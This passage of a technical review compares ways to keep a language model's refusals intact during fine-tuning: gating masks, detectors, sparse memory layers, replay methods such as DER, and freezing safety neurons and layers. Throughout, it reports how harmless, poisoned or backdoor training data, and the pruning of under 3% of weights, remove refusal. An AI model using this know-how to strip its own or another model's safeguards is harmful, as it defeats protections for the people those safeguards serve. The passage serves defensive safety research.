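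$$P(\text{refuse})=\frac{e^4}{e^4+e^1}\approx 95\%.$$

The tutor subnetwork then adds 5 to the compliance score, raising it to 6. The safety weights haven't changed and the refusal score is still 4, but the probability of refusing has dropped to $e^4/(e^4+e^6)$, or about 12%.

Fine-tuning could easily teach the subnetwork to do this. Every worked solution answers its question, so a general push towards answering lowers the error on all of them. The data include no harmful requests, so training never penalises the push on those. The refusal score could also fall, even with the safety units' weights unchanged, because safety units in later layers take their input from a stream that the tutor's earlier units have already altered. They might then contribute 2 instead of 4.

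*When Safety Routing Breaks* found a similar pattern in a real model. Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 100 harmless Alpaca examples and converted its residual stream into token scores after every layer. On harmful requests, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. The fine-tuning updated all the model's weights, so the result doesn't prove that frozen safety units would be outweighed in the same way.

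The LoRA runs in the same paper are closer to this design, because the original weights stay frozen beside the adapter. The researchers first gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, which brought its attack success rate to 0%. The rate rose to 11% after LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples and to 31.2% after 5,000, compared with 59.6% and 67.6% after full fine-tuning. Freezing the original weights may well have helped, but it did not keep the model safe.

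The company could add refusals to the tutor's training data, which would train the subnetwork not to make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. This method is called replay, and it might work just as well without gates.

### A detector switches safety on

A third design runs the tutor subnetwork on maths questions and the original network on anything that looks dangerous. When a detector flags the pipe-bomb question, the system restores the original weights and mask, so the safety weights are both intact and in use, and the model declines as it did before fine-tuning.

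Protection now depends mostly on the detector. Suppose it misses 5% of harmful requests, the tutor answers 60% of those it receives, and the original model answers 1% of the ones that the detector catches. The combined attack success rate is

$$0.05\times0.60+0.95\times0.01\approx4\%.$$

Making the original model perfect would lower this only to 3%. Halving the detector's misses would lower it to about 2.5%.

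A detector this good also makes the gates less necessary. Once it flags a request, the provider could block the request or send it to an untouched copy of the original model. If the tutor were an ordinary LoRA adapter, the provider could leave the adapter out for flagged requests. Gating would need another advantage, such as producing a better tutor using the same amount of memory.

### Five conditions for protecting a skill

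The three designs fail in different ways, and together they show what gating needs in order to protect a skill.

1. The system knows the context, both in training and in use. The company knows when it is training a tutor, but a pupil's message carries no label.
2. The old and new skills can live in separate parts of the network. If they need the same units, a mask either exposes the old skill to training or deprives the new one of capacity.
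3. Nobody needs the old skill while the new context is active. The first design fails here, since it turns refusal off for the whole maths lesson.
4. The loss comes from overwriting. When new units outweigh old ones, as in the example with scores of 4 and 6, protecting the old weights does not address the cause.
5. Whoever trains the model leaves the gate in place. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) makes the same objection to protective fine-tuning methods in general, because they all assume that the later trainer follows a prescribed recipe.

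The image tasks met all five conditions. Masse and colleagues supplied the task labels and did all the training. The gated layers started untrained, so random masks could give each task mostly separate units. The forgetting came largely from overwriting, and they never tested the network on digits from one permutation with another permutation's mask on.

The third condition is hard to meet for safety because a harmful request can arrive in any context, so the tutor needs its refusals while the tutoring mask is on. Some requests belong to both contexts, such as a word problem that asks for the quantity of each ingredient in a bomb. Each customer's subnetwork could learn its own refusals, but the provider would then have to repeat safety training for every customer instead of preserving the original.

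### No idle units

The second condition is hard to meet in an existing model. In the image network, each task left some weights unused, and training on later tasks could adjust this "reservoir", as Masse and colleagues call it. A dense language model has no such reservoir, because it runs all its units on every token and pretraining has already adjusted all its weights. Any mask would therefore switch off units that the model is using.

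Randomly switching off 80% of Llama-3-8B's hidden units would leave about 2,870 active per layer. This would almost certainly wreck the model's English along with its refusals, and the model would then have to relearn how to write from a few thousand worked solutions, using only the remaining units. Masse and colleagues raised a version of this problem when they warned that activating the right circuits for a task might be impractical if a network stores what it has learned diffusely.

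Switching off fewer units keeps more of the model's ability but weakens the protection. If the tutor keeps a random 90% of the units, its training can change about 90% of the units that refusal uses. The trade-off is also worse than in the image network. There, the weights between hidden layers had a gate at each end, so a mask that left 20% of the units on let training change only 4% of those weights. In a transformer, the residual stream has no gates, so each feedforward weight is gated at only one end and the same mask lets training change 20% of them.

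Even in a small network trained from scratch, there may be no proportion of units to switch off that both protects earlier learning and leaves enough capacity for new learning. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applied XdG to networks that learned to reproduce a series of mathematical systems, such as the Lorenz equations. With few units switched off, each new system disrupted the earlier ones. With 90% or 95% off, the networks had too little capacity left to learn each system well. No setting in between solved both problems.

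The company could instead choose the mask by function, to keep the tutor from using the units that produce refusal. Refusal circuits as small as those in *SafeEvo* would leave plenty of units for maths. But when Yu and colleagues repeated their search independently on the same model, the circuits overlapped by only 26% on average, so a mask based on one of them might miss units that refusal normally uses. Each circuit also refused 100% of a separate set of harmful requests, but the search never rewarded a circuit for answering harmless questions, so it may have found neurons that make the model refuse everything.

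Masking updates avoids the shortage of idle units because every unit keeps running. Retault and Berreby tested this on a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters, teaching it to recognise handwritten digits presented as rows of numbers while changing only about 3.5% of its adapter weights. The model largely kept its skills in common-sense reasoning and school maths, but they didn't measure refusal. A random choice of weights preserved those skills about as well as a carefully selected one.

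Searches turned up no direct test of XdG-style masks on refusal. The closest work is the second half of *SafeEvo*, which uses a mask to limit safety training updates to the refusal circuit. Here the choice of weights did matter. Over four training runs, Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate on HarmBench was 5.5% when safety training changed only the circuit and 20.3% when it changed an equally large random set of weights.

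Confining supervised safety training to the circuit produced fewer harmful answers than ordinary LoRA on Llama, but more on Qwen and Mistral. It reduced over-refusal in all three models. On Llama, the over-refusal rate was 1.6%, compared with 18.8% for ordinary LoRA, although the model also answered more of the unsafe prompts in the same benchmark (62.0% against 50.5%). So a mask can keep safety training in a small part of a model with tolerable drawbacks, which meets half of the second condition. Yu and colleagues did not then fine-tune these models for another task, so it is unknown whether the models would still refuse harmful requests after the remaining weights were trained on maths, for example.

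### Why it may still be worth trying

Provider-run fine-tuning is the most promising setting, because the provider can keep the gate in place and always knows which customer's mask to load. If the customer just wants a good tutor, protection only has to limit accidental damage, and even partial protection is useful. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that freezing layers helped several models keep refusing when the training data contained a few harmful examples, but refusal nearly disappeared when it contained a hundred.

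The sequence of tasks is also short. Every customer starts from the same safety-trained model, so there are two tasks to keep apart instead of a hundred. Gating alone and stabilisation both worked well on ten image tasks, so gating may have less of an advantage here than in its best results.

A gating mask for all 458,752 hidden units of Llama-3-8B takes up only 57 kilobytes, and applying it requires hardly any extra computation. Unlike replay, gating needs no stored safety examples. The provider could also combine gating with replay. If the safety units still contribute their 4 points to refusal, the replayed examples only have to train the tutor subnetwork not to add 5 to compliance when a request is harmful. That may take fewer examples than rebuilding refusals that fine-tuning has overwritten.

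## Continual-learning methods tried on language models

Among methods tried on large models, the most similar to gating is sparse memory fine-tuning, which stores new knowledge in a small set of seldom-used parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. Its developers tested it on facts but not on refusal. Alssum and colleagues tested continual-learning methods on refusal, and they recommend one that keeps training the model to refuse while it learns the customer's task, without assigning them separate parameters.

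### Writing new facts into spare slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning needs a model with a memory layer, which takes the place of a feedforward block. The layer holds a long list of slots, each with a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, both of them trainable vectors. For each token, the layer computes a query $q$ from the residual stream, finds the set $I$ of slots whose keys match it best, and adds up their values, giving more weight to better matches:

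$$y=\sum_{i\in I}s_i v_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j\in I}e^{q\cdot k_j}} .$$

Slots outside $I$ contribute nothing to that token. The layer therefore acts as a gate controlled by the input's content, so it needs no task label. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) made very large memories practical by building each key from two halves. A thousand options for each half give a million keys, but the layer compares the query with only two thousand half-keys. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to 128 billion memory parameters. Its models beat ordinary ones trained with more than twice the computation, with the largest gains on factual questions.

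Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, pretrained a model of 1.3 billion parameters with a million-slot memory in the middle. Sparse reading alone did not prevent forgetting. When they fine-tuned every slot that the new data read, the model still lost earlier knowledge, probably because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. They therefore borrowed TF-IDF, a formula from document search that finds the words most specific to a document, and used it to score each slot:

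$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}.$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch reads slot $i$, $B$ is a set of 1,000 batches of pretraining text, and $n_i$ is how many of those batches read slot $i$ at least once. A slot that accounts for 1% of the current batch's reads scores 0.046 if nine of the pretraining batches read it, and zero if all of them did.

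In the main test, training updates only the 500 highest-scoring slots. The other slots used for the batch still contribute to the output, but they and the rest of the model stay frozen for that step. The method therefore masks updates within a layer that already keeps most of its slots inactive. Interference stays low because changing a slot affects only the inputs that use it, and general text seldom uses the chosen slots, whereas a LoRA adapter acts on every token.

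Lin and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using batches of 64 paraphrases of the same fact, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% after LoRA and by 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught the model the new facts at least as well. Each method used the training algorithm that suited it best, which explains some of the gap. When all three used the same algorithm, the sparse method still caused less forgetting, but by a smaller margin.

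The model forgot significantly more when Lin and colleagues used the trivia questions themselves, instead of pretraining text, as the background for scoring slots. This dependence on background text could be a problem for refusal, because ordinary web pages contain few refusals. If the memory layer stored some of a model's refusal behaviour, the slots holding it might look unused and therefore free to overwrite. A provider could probably fix this by adding harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the background text.

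If the maths tutor stored its lessons in such slots, the model would mostly read other slots when asked the pipe-bomb question, so the tutor's training would have little chance to overwrite or outweigh the refusal. A fixed tutoring mask can't offer this protection. The weak point might be the first few words of the answer, because a habit of starting every reply helpfully could end up in slots that the model reads for every request.

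### Smaller gains in an existing chat model

Most released chat models have no memory layers, so someone has to add them. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feedforward blocks in Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model, with new memory layers. This badly disrupted the model, so they trained the new layers on general conversations to restore it. The repaired model learned new trivia within a few hundred steps. With full fine-tuning, the model learned less in that time and consistently got worse at school maths.

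Gupta, Shah and colleagues reported less encouraging results in a May 2026 follow-up, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They trained the same model on medical exam questions. Sparse memory fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 2.5 points, from 34.4% to 36.9%, while LoRA raised it by 4.6 points and full fine-tuning by 5.4. On trivia questions, which tested forgetting, accuracy fell from 25.6% to 25.2% with the sparse method, to 19.3% with LoRA and to 16.3% with full fine-tuning.

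Even this result required changes to the method. Gupta and colleagues kept the original feedforward blocks and added the memory beside them. Replacing the blocks lowered trivia scores by 5 to 8 points and raised medical scores by only about one point. This fits the earlier argument that a dense model has no idle units. Adding memory creates some, but it increases the parameter count of a model this small by about 10%. They also replaced TF-IDF with a different formula for choosing slots. With TF-IDF, the medical gain was 0.2 points unless training could also adjust the strength of the memory's output.

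Gupta and colleagues' method learned half as much as LoRA, so it would naturally forget less, and they did not compare it with a LoRA run stopped at the same smaller gain. Lin and colleagues tested a wide range of training settings, and their sparse method gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting throughout, but their model had its memory from the start.

None of the three papers measured refusal. They measured factual knowledge, school maths and general language skill. The two Qwen studies started with a chat model, so they could easily have tested its refusals before and after training.

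### Refusal as the first of two tasks

Alssum and colleagues took a version of Llama-2-7B with no safety training and safety-trained it themselves, using 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look dangerous, with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on one of three tasks: GSM8K, SST2 (judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative) or writing Python code. They averaged the attack success rate over three sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

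The six methods they compared work as follows:

- EWC is the stabilisation method from the image experiments.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) runs the customer's examples through both the current model and the safety-trained one, and penalises differences between their final hidden states.
- MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it compares the value after safety training with the value after task training and keeps whichever lies further from the pretrained one.
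- A-GEM stores some safety examples and uses them to check each update.
- Refresh learning replays stored safety examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each learning step.
- Dark experience replay (DER) replays stored safety examples together with the safety-trained model's original output scores.

The methods that store safety examples kept only 5% as many as there were customer examples, or 250 for GSM8K. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on the customer's task, both after training on harmless data.

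| Method | GSM8K | SST2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| Refresh | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |

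All three methods that keep safety examples held the attack success rate below 2% on every task. EWC did much worse. Its penalty was too weak to protect refusal from the maths data, and it still cut coding accuracy by more than half. On harmless data, A-GEM was nearly as safe as DER and slightly more accurate on all three tasks, so DER has no clear lead.

### How dark experience replay works

DER trains the model to keep producing the same logits it produced before fine-tuning, but only on the stored safety examples. Logits are the raw scores a model assigns to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities.

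1. Before fine-tuning, run the safety-trained model on each stored request and its refusal, and record the logits $z$ at every token of the refusal.
2. During fine-tuning, draw some of the customer's examples and some stored ones.
3. Compute the usual error on the customer's examples. On the stored ones, compute the squared difference between the current logits $f_\theta(x)$ and the recorded ones.
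4. Add the two, with a weight $\lambda$ on the second, and update the model to reduce the sum:

$$L=L_{\text{customer}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|f_\theta(x)-z\bigr\|^2 .$$

Logits carry more information than a sample refusal does. Suppose the original model gave "Sorry" a score of 7 and "Sure" a score of 1 for the first word of an answer to a harmful request. If fine-tuning raises "Sure" to 5, the squared difference from its original score is 16, and training pushes the score back down even though "Sorry" still scores higher. Ordinary replay would do little to lower the score until "Sure" had become likely.

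Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) invented the method for image classifiers in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*. On their tests, which included 20 permuted-MNIST tasks, it beat both SI and a version of EWC by what they call an "unbridgeable" gap. They suspect that stabilisation fails because it estimates a weight's importance during an early task, and the estimate becomes unreliable after the network trains on later tasks. Replay also beat progressive networks, which isolate tasks completely by adding a new network for each one.

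DER's advantage over A-GEM appears when the customer's data include harmful examples. Alssum and colleagues replaced 10% of each dataset with harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They dropped three of the methods and added three existing defences: SafeInstr, which mixes ordinary refusals into the data; Lisa, which alternates between safety data and customer data; and SafeLoRA, which projects the adapter's changes onto weight directions associated with safety.

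| Method | GSM8K | SST2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7% / 22.4% | 78.3% / 94.5% | 86.9% / 20.1% |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4% / 23.0% | 72.4% / 94.7% | 35.5% / 18.3% |
| A-GEM | 16.6% / 20.6% | 15.0% / 94.6% | 6.8% / 17.7% |
| SafeInstr | 5.8% / 21.4% | 6.4% / 94.7% | 7.2% / 19.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.3% |
| Lisa | 1.8% / 20.0% | 6.6% / 95.1% | 1.2% / 17.1% |
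| DER | 2.3% / 20.8% | 5.9% / 94.3% | 1.7% / 19.5% |

A-GEM suffers because it only vetoes. It compares the gradient from the customer's data, $g_u$, with the gradient from the stored safety examples, $g_s$. If the two conflict ($g_u\cdot g_s<0$), it removes the conflicting part:

$$g_u\leftarrow g_u-\frac{g_u\cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s .$$

The corrected update should leave the error on the stored refusals roughly unchanged. It never reduces that error, so any increase that still occurs remains, whereas DER repairs such damage at every step.

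The LwF figures look odd because its attack success rates are identical with harmless and poisoned data on all three tasks. When 20% of the examples in the GSM8K data were harmful, LwF's rate jumped to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5% and Lisa's 3.9%. At 30%, DER's rate was still only 4.8%. DER also needed few stored safety examples. With 50 instead of 250, its attack success rate on the 10% mixture was 3.5%.

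DER is therefore the best all-round choice in these tests, although Lisa was safer in two of the three poisoned cases. The evidence for models other than Llama is thinner, because Alssum and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B only on GSM8K and did not say whether the data were clean or poisoned. DER reduced the attack success rate from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma, with little or no loss of maths accuracy. Lisa reduced the rate on Gemma to 0.6%, but maths accuracy fell by almost a third.

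MagMax and SafeLoRA are the most similar to gating because, after training, they select which weight changes to keep. Both did worse than DER, but that is little evidence of how a gate would perform during training.

### What replay preserves and what it re-teaches

Replay protects refusal while letting every weight in the adapter serve both tasks. The training error includes failures to refuse harmful requests, so the model is trained to refuse them while it learns maths. This deals with both outweighing and overwriting, whichever weights are responsible. The model learns to distinguish the two kinds of request by their content, so it needs no task label.

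Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested DER and ordinary replay separately in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* and showed that they achieve this in different ways. They fine-tuned two chat models on three tasks in a row (code, German summaries and science questions) and mixed 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 examples. The safety examples were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench, followed by over-refusal on a particularly hard set of harmless prompts, both averaged over three task orders.

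| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% / 13.0% | 5.8% / 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% / 3.9% | 38.3% / 11.1% |
| Ordinary replay | 1.0% / 66.4% | 1.2% / 77.2% |
| DER | 46.7% / 18.1% | 4.9% / 74.9% |
| Both together | 7.1% / 60.5% | 1.4% / 72.3% |

DER kept each model close to its original behavior. This worked well for Llama, which was already fairly safe, but Mistral had answered half of the harmful requests at the start and still did after DER. With ordinary replay, Mistral refused almost all of the harmful requests, but it also refused two thirds of the difficult harmless prompts. Scores on the customer's tasks were similar throughout, so a provider that checked only those scores would miss the over-refusal.

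Alssum and colleagues also found that DER models refused more harmless prompts in the poisoned runs, 9% to 16% compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. They don't report how often the safety-trained model refused harmless prompts before fine-tuning, so DER may have preserved some of this over-refusal from the original model.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then computed each model's "refusal direction", the average difference between the residual stream on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. On Mistral, DER left this direction almost unchanged (a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original), while ordinary replay changed it considerably (0.72) and still produced far fewer harmful answers. On Llama, deleting each model's own refusal direction removed 71% of refusals after DER but only 6% after ordinary replay. The replayed model apparently refuses through some other mechanism, though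 the researchers caution that they examined only one layer. Gating is meant to preserve the original refusal mechanism, but a model may be able to refuse just as reliably without it.

The most obvious obstacle to replay is that developers rarely publish their safety examples, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has no original examples to replay. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had the model generate safety-related requests and answer them. A separate classifier flagged unsafe answers, which the researchers replaced with safe ones. When these examples made up 10% of the training data for five harmless tasks, the average share of harmful answers was 0.6% for Llama 3, compared with 6.3% without them, and 13.7% for Mistral, compared with 45.5%. For OLMo 2, the only one of the models whose original safety data are public, the synthetic examples worked about as well as the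 real ones.

Most of the reduction came from the corrected answers. Llama 3's rate of harmful answers was still 5.9% when Fang and colleagues replayed its answers unfiltered, and 5.0% when they discarded the unsafe ones. Poor safety data can also make a model more harmful. Mixing in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised Llama 3's rate to 31.6%. Fang and colleagues measured harmful answers and task accuracy, so their results don't show whether over-refusal rose.

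Replay leaves less for gating to improve on than the image experiments suggested. It works with a few hundred examples and no special architecture, but it protects only the behaviour that those examples cover. A gate might also protect behaviour that the examples leave out, if that behaviour used the same reserved parts of the network.

### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

A provider can also filter the customer's data instead of adding to it. Bach and colleagues choose training examples by the size of the gradient each one produces, and their method needs no safety examples. For each batch, it computes every example's error and discards examples whose error is more than one standard deviation from the average. It then computes a gradient for each remaining example and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median in size.

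They tested this on four harmless datasets in a row: Dolly, GSM8K, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The average attack success rate over the four stages was 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 36.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 18.3% compared with 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 6.0% compared with 16.6% for Qwen3-4B. Training on a random fifth of the data also helped a little, lowering the rates to 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8% respectively, so part of the benefit comes from training on less. Accuracy on the customer's tasks was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama and higher on both Qwen models. Truthfulness also held up better, with Qwen2.5 scoring 42.5% on the TruthfulQA test, compared with 38.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

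The baselines include an isolation method, O-LoRA, which trains each task's adapter in directions orthogonal to those of earlier adapters. It reached 16.5%, 23.3% and 6.8%, better than EWC on all three models and close to sample selection on the smallest. It added 3% to the training time, compared with about 50% for sample selection. O-LoRA separates the customer's tasks from one another, but safety training came before the first adapter, so it isn't obvious why refusal should benefit.

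Limiting the size of every update without excluding any examples reduced Qwen2.5's rate only to 31.2%, so the content of the high-gradient examples must matter too. Bach and colleagues found that these examples had unusually short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens against 54.6 for the medium-gradient group, and that many were classification or closed questions. They suspect that such examples move the model back towards its state before safety training.

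Their judge was Llama Guard 3, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that an automatic judge from the same family labelled many single-letter replies as unsafe. Filtering out terse answers may therefore lower the measured attack success rate by partly preserving the model's ability to hold a conversation, without making the model much safer. The method is also untested on poisoned data, where a harmful request with a fluent, compliant answer of ordinary length might produce a medium-sized gradient and pass the filter.

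## Freezing the neurons and layers that carry refusal

Replay lets fine-tuning change every weight in the adapter, whereas freezing identifies the weights that produce refusal and blocks all updates to them. The frozen weights still run on every request, so this design needs no task label and never switches refusal off. Freezing is therefore a fairly clean test of one condition for gating. If fine-tuning weakens refusal by overwriting the weights that produce it, a model with those weights intact should still refuse.

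### A small set of safety weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama-2-7B-chat for such weights. They scored each weight $W_{ij}$ by roughly how much the error $L$ on a set of answers would change if that weight were zero:

$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb{E}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right| .$$

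Wei and colleagues computed the score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that scored highly only on the refusals. Deleting these weights, less than 3% of the model, raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before the deletion. When they instead deleted the weights with the highest refusal scores, without excluding those that also scored highly on ordinary answers, accuracy fell to about 35%, because many of those weights also support general language ability.

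They then froze the weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the model on harmless Alpaca examples. With ten examples and nothing frozen, the attack success rate rose to 53%. Freezing 48% of the weights lowered this to 34%, and freezing 67% lowered it to 23%. With 50 examples the rate was 91%. Freezing 48% of the weights made no difference, and freezing 67% lowered it only to 85%. These rates probably overstate the harm, since the test counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, but they do show that the model no longer reliably refused.

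The results of the two experiments are compatible. Deleting part of a model can show that refusal depends on that part now, but not that freezing it will preserve refusal during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights.

### Evidence that freezing helps

Li and Kim (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that a model able to answer harmful requests already has the necessary knowledge, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between complying and refusing, and give it a few standard ways to refuse. Such a simple task should need few units.

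They found these units by scoring each one: they measured how much its activation varied across a set of prompts and multiplied the variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights. They then compared the scores on safety prompts and ordinary prompts to sort the units into four groups. In Llama-2-7B-chat, 1.3% of the units served only safety, 13% served only general ability, 15% seemed redundant and the remaining 71%, roughly, served both purposes. Deleting the 1.3% raised the average attack success rate from 10% to 66% and lowered accuracy on ordinary tests by little more than one point.

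Li and Kim then fine-tuned on two harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. In one version they froze the safety-only units and the most important 6% of the mixed units. In the other they froze the safety-only units and all the mixed units, which in Llama 2 left less than 30% of the units trainable. The table gives the share of answers that received GPT-4's worst harmfulness score.

| Model and data | Before | Nothing frozen | Safety units and 6% of mixed units frozen | Safety units and all mixed units frozen |
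|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

The larger freeze prevented about three quarters of the increase in the best case and about a fifth in the worst, so Li and Kim overstate the result when they describe it as preserving the model's safety. They doubled the number of training passes for the frozen models so that these learned the new data as well as the others did. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the frozen models were safer because they had learned less. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning, so limiting the number of trainable weights doesn't by itself preserve refusal. But a LoRA adapter still acts throughout the model, so freezing an equally large random set of units would have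 been a better comparison.

The results also differ from Wei and colleagues' partly because Li and Kim had less damage to prevent. Both groups tested on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. Li and Kim's ordinary Alpaca run raised the rate of answers without a refusal phrase to only 5.3%. Wei and colleagues had reached 94% with 100 Alpaca examples on the same model, so Wei and colleagues' training recipe must have been much harsher.

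One of Li and Kim's side experiments is relevant to whether a dense model has spare capacity that gating could use. They taught a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions by training only the 20% of units that seemed redundant. It did about as well as a fully fine-tuned model on most tests, but better on school maths (13.4% against 8.8%) and worse on general knowledge (33.7% against 37.8%). A mask that selects the least useful units may therefore leave more room for a new skill than a random mask would. They didn't test whether training those units affects refusal.

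Other researchers freeze whole layers. Shen Li, Liuyi Yao and colleagues introduced safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT) in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). They compared the model's internal vectors for pairs of prompts and found that the vectors for harmless and malicious prompts begin to diverge in a block of middle layers, which they call safety layers. They refined the edges of the block by scaling up its weights and checking whether the model more often refused harmless questions that contain dangerous-sounding words. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the safety layers are layers 6 to 12 of 32. SPPFT freezes these layers and fine-tunes the rest.

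According to Baek's seminar slides, the developers tested SPPFT on ordinary data, "implicit" attacks, backdoor data (which teach a model to comply when a trigger appears) and openly harmful data. Models trained with SPPFT gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned models and did about as well on the customer's task. Lee and colleagues mention only the ordinary and backdoor data, so the two accounts differ on whether the original tests included openly harmful examples.

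In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate the safety neurons from the "foundation" neurons earlier, before anyone fine-tunes the model, and report that its safety mechanisms then survive later training. Gating would need a similar separation.

### The depth at which refusal can be restored

Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test of freezing so far, on six safety-trained models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (a Llama derivative), two sizes of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on between 5 and 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, repeated every run with three random seeds, and measured refusal on AdvBench.

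To decide which layers to freeze, they first asked where fine-tuning had done its damage, using a technique called activation patching. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text. At one chosen layer $\ell$, they replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the original model's,

$$h_\ell^{\text{fine-tuned}}\leftarrow h_\ell^{\text{original}},$$

both for the prompt and for every token of the answer. The fine-tuned model's later layers then finished the computation. If the model refuses again, those later layers can still produce a refusal from the original input, even though fine-tuning has changed them too. The layers up to $\ell$ are then the natural candidates for protection.

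In Llama fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, refusal recovered abruptly between layers 12 and 15. Patching layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of the prompts, patching layer 15 on 77% to 91%, and patching layer 18 on 90% to 93%. Lee and colleagues define the restoration depth as the shallowest measured layer at which refusal recovers to at least half its maximum, which here is layer 15. Requiring a quarter or three quarters of the maximum gives the same layer.

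They also checked that the refusals weren't just caused by foreign activations disrupting the model. Patching in the original model's activations from a harmless prompt restored refusal on at most 10% of harmful prompts. Activations from a different harmful prompt restored about half of the refusals in the middle layers and nearly all at layer 27. So the transplanted activations must carry information about whether a request is harmful, and in the middle layers, taking them from the same request also helps.

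### Refusal disappears after 100 harmful examples

The obvious defence is to freeze every layer up to the restoration depth and repeat the fine-tuning. For Llama, Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17, slightly more than the patching result required. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network, to separate the effect of freezing layers 0 to 17 from the effect of training fewer weights.

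Before fine-tuning, the models refused 91% to 100% of the harmful requests. The table shows the results after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. "Unsafe" is the share of answers that Llama Guard labelled unsafe, and each range covers the three seeds.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal with freeze | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe with freeze | Unsafe with control freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
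| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 88–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Refusal was as low as it had been with nothing frozen. Full fine-tuning of Llama with the same layers frozen also left refusal at 0% to 1%, so LoRA was not the cause. The choice of layers did not explain the result either. Lee and colleagues froze the published SPPFT layers in the four models for which SPPFT's developers had identified them, and refusal ended between 0% and 19%. In all four models, they could not clearly distinguish the effect of SPPFT from that of freezing an equally wide block elsewhere.

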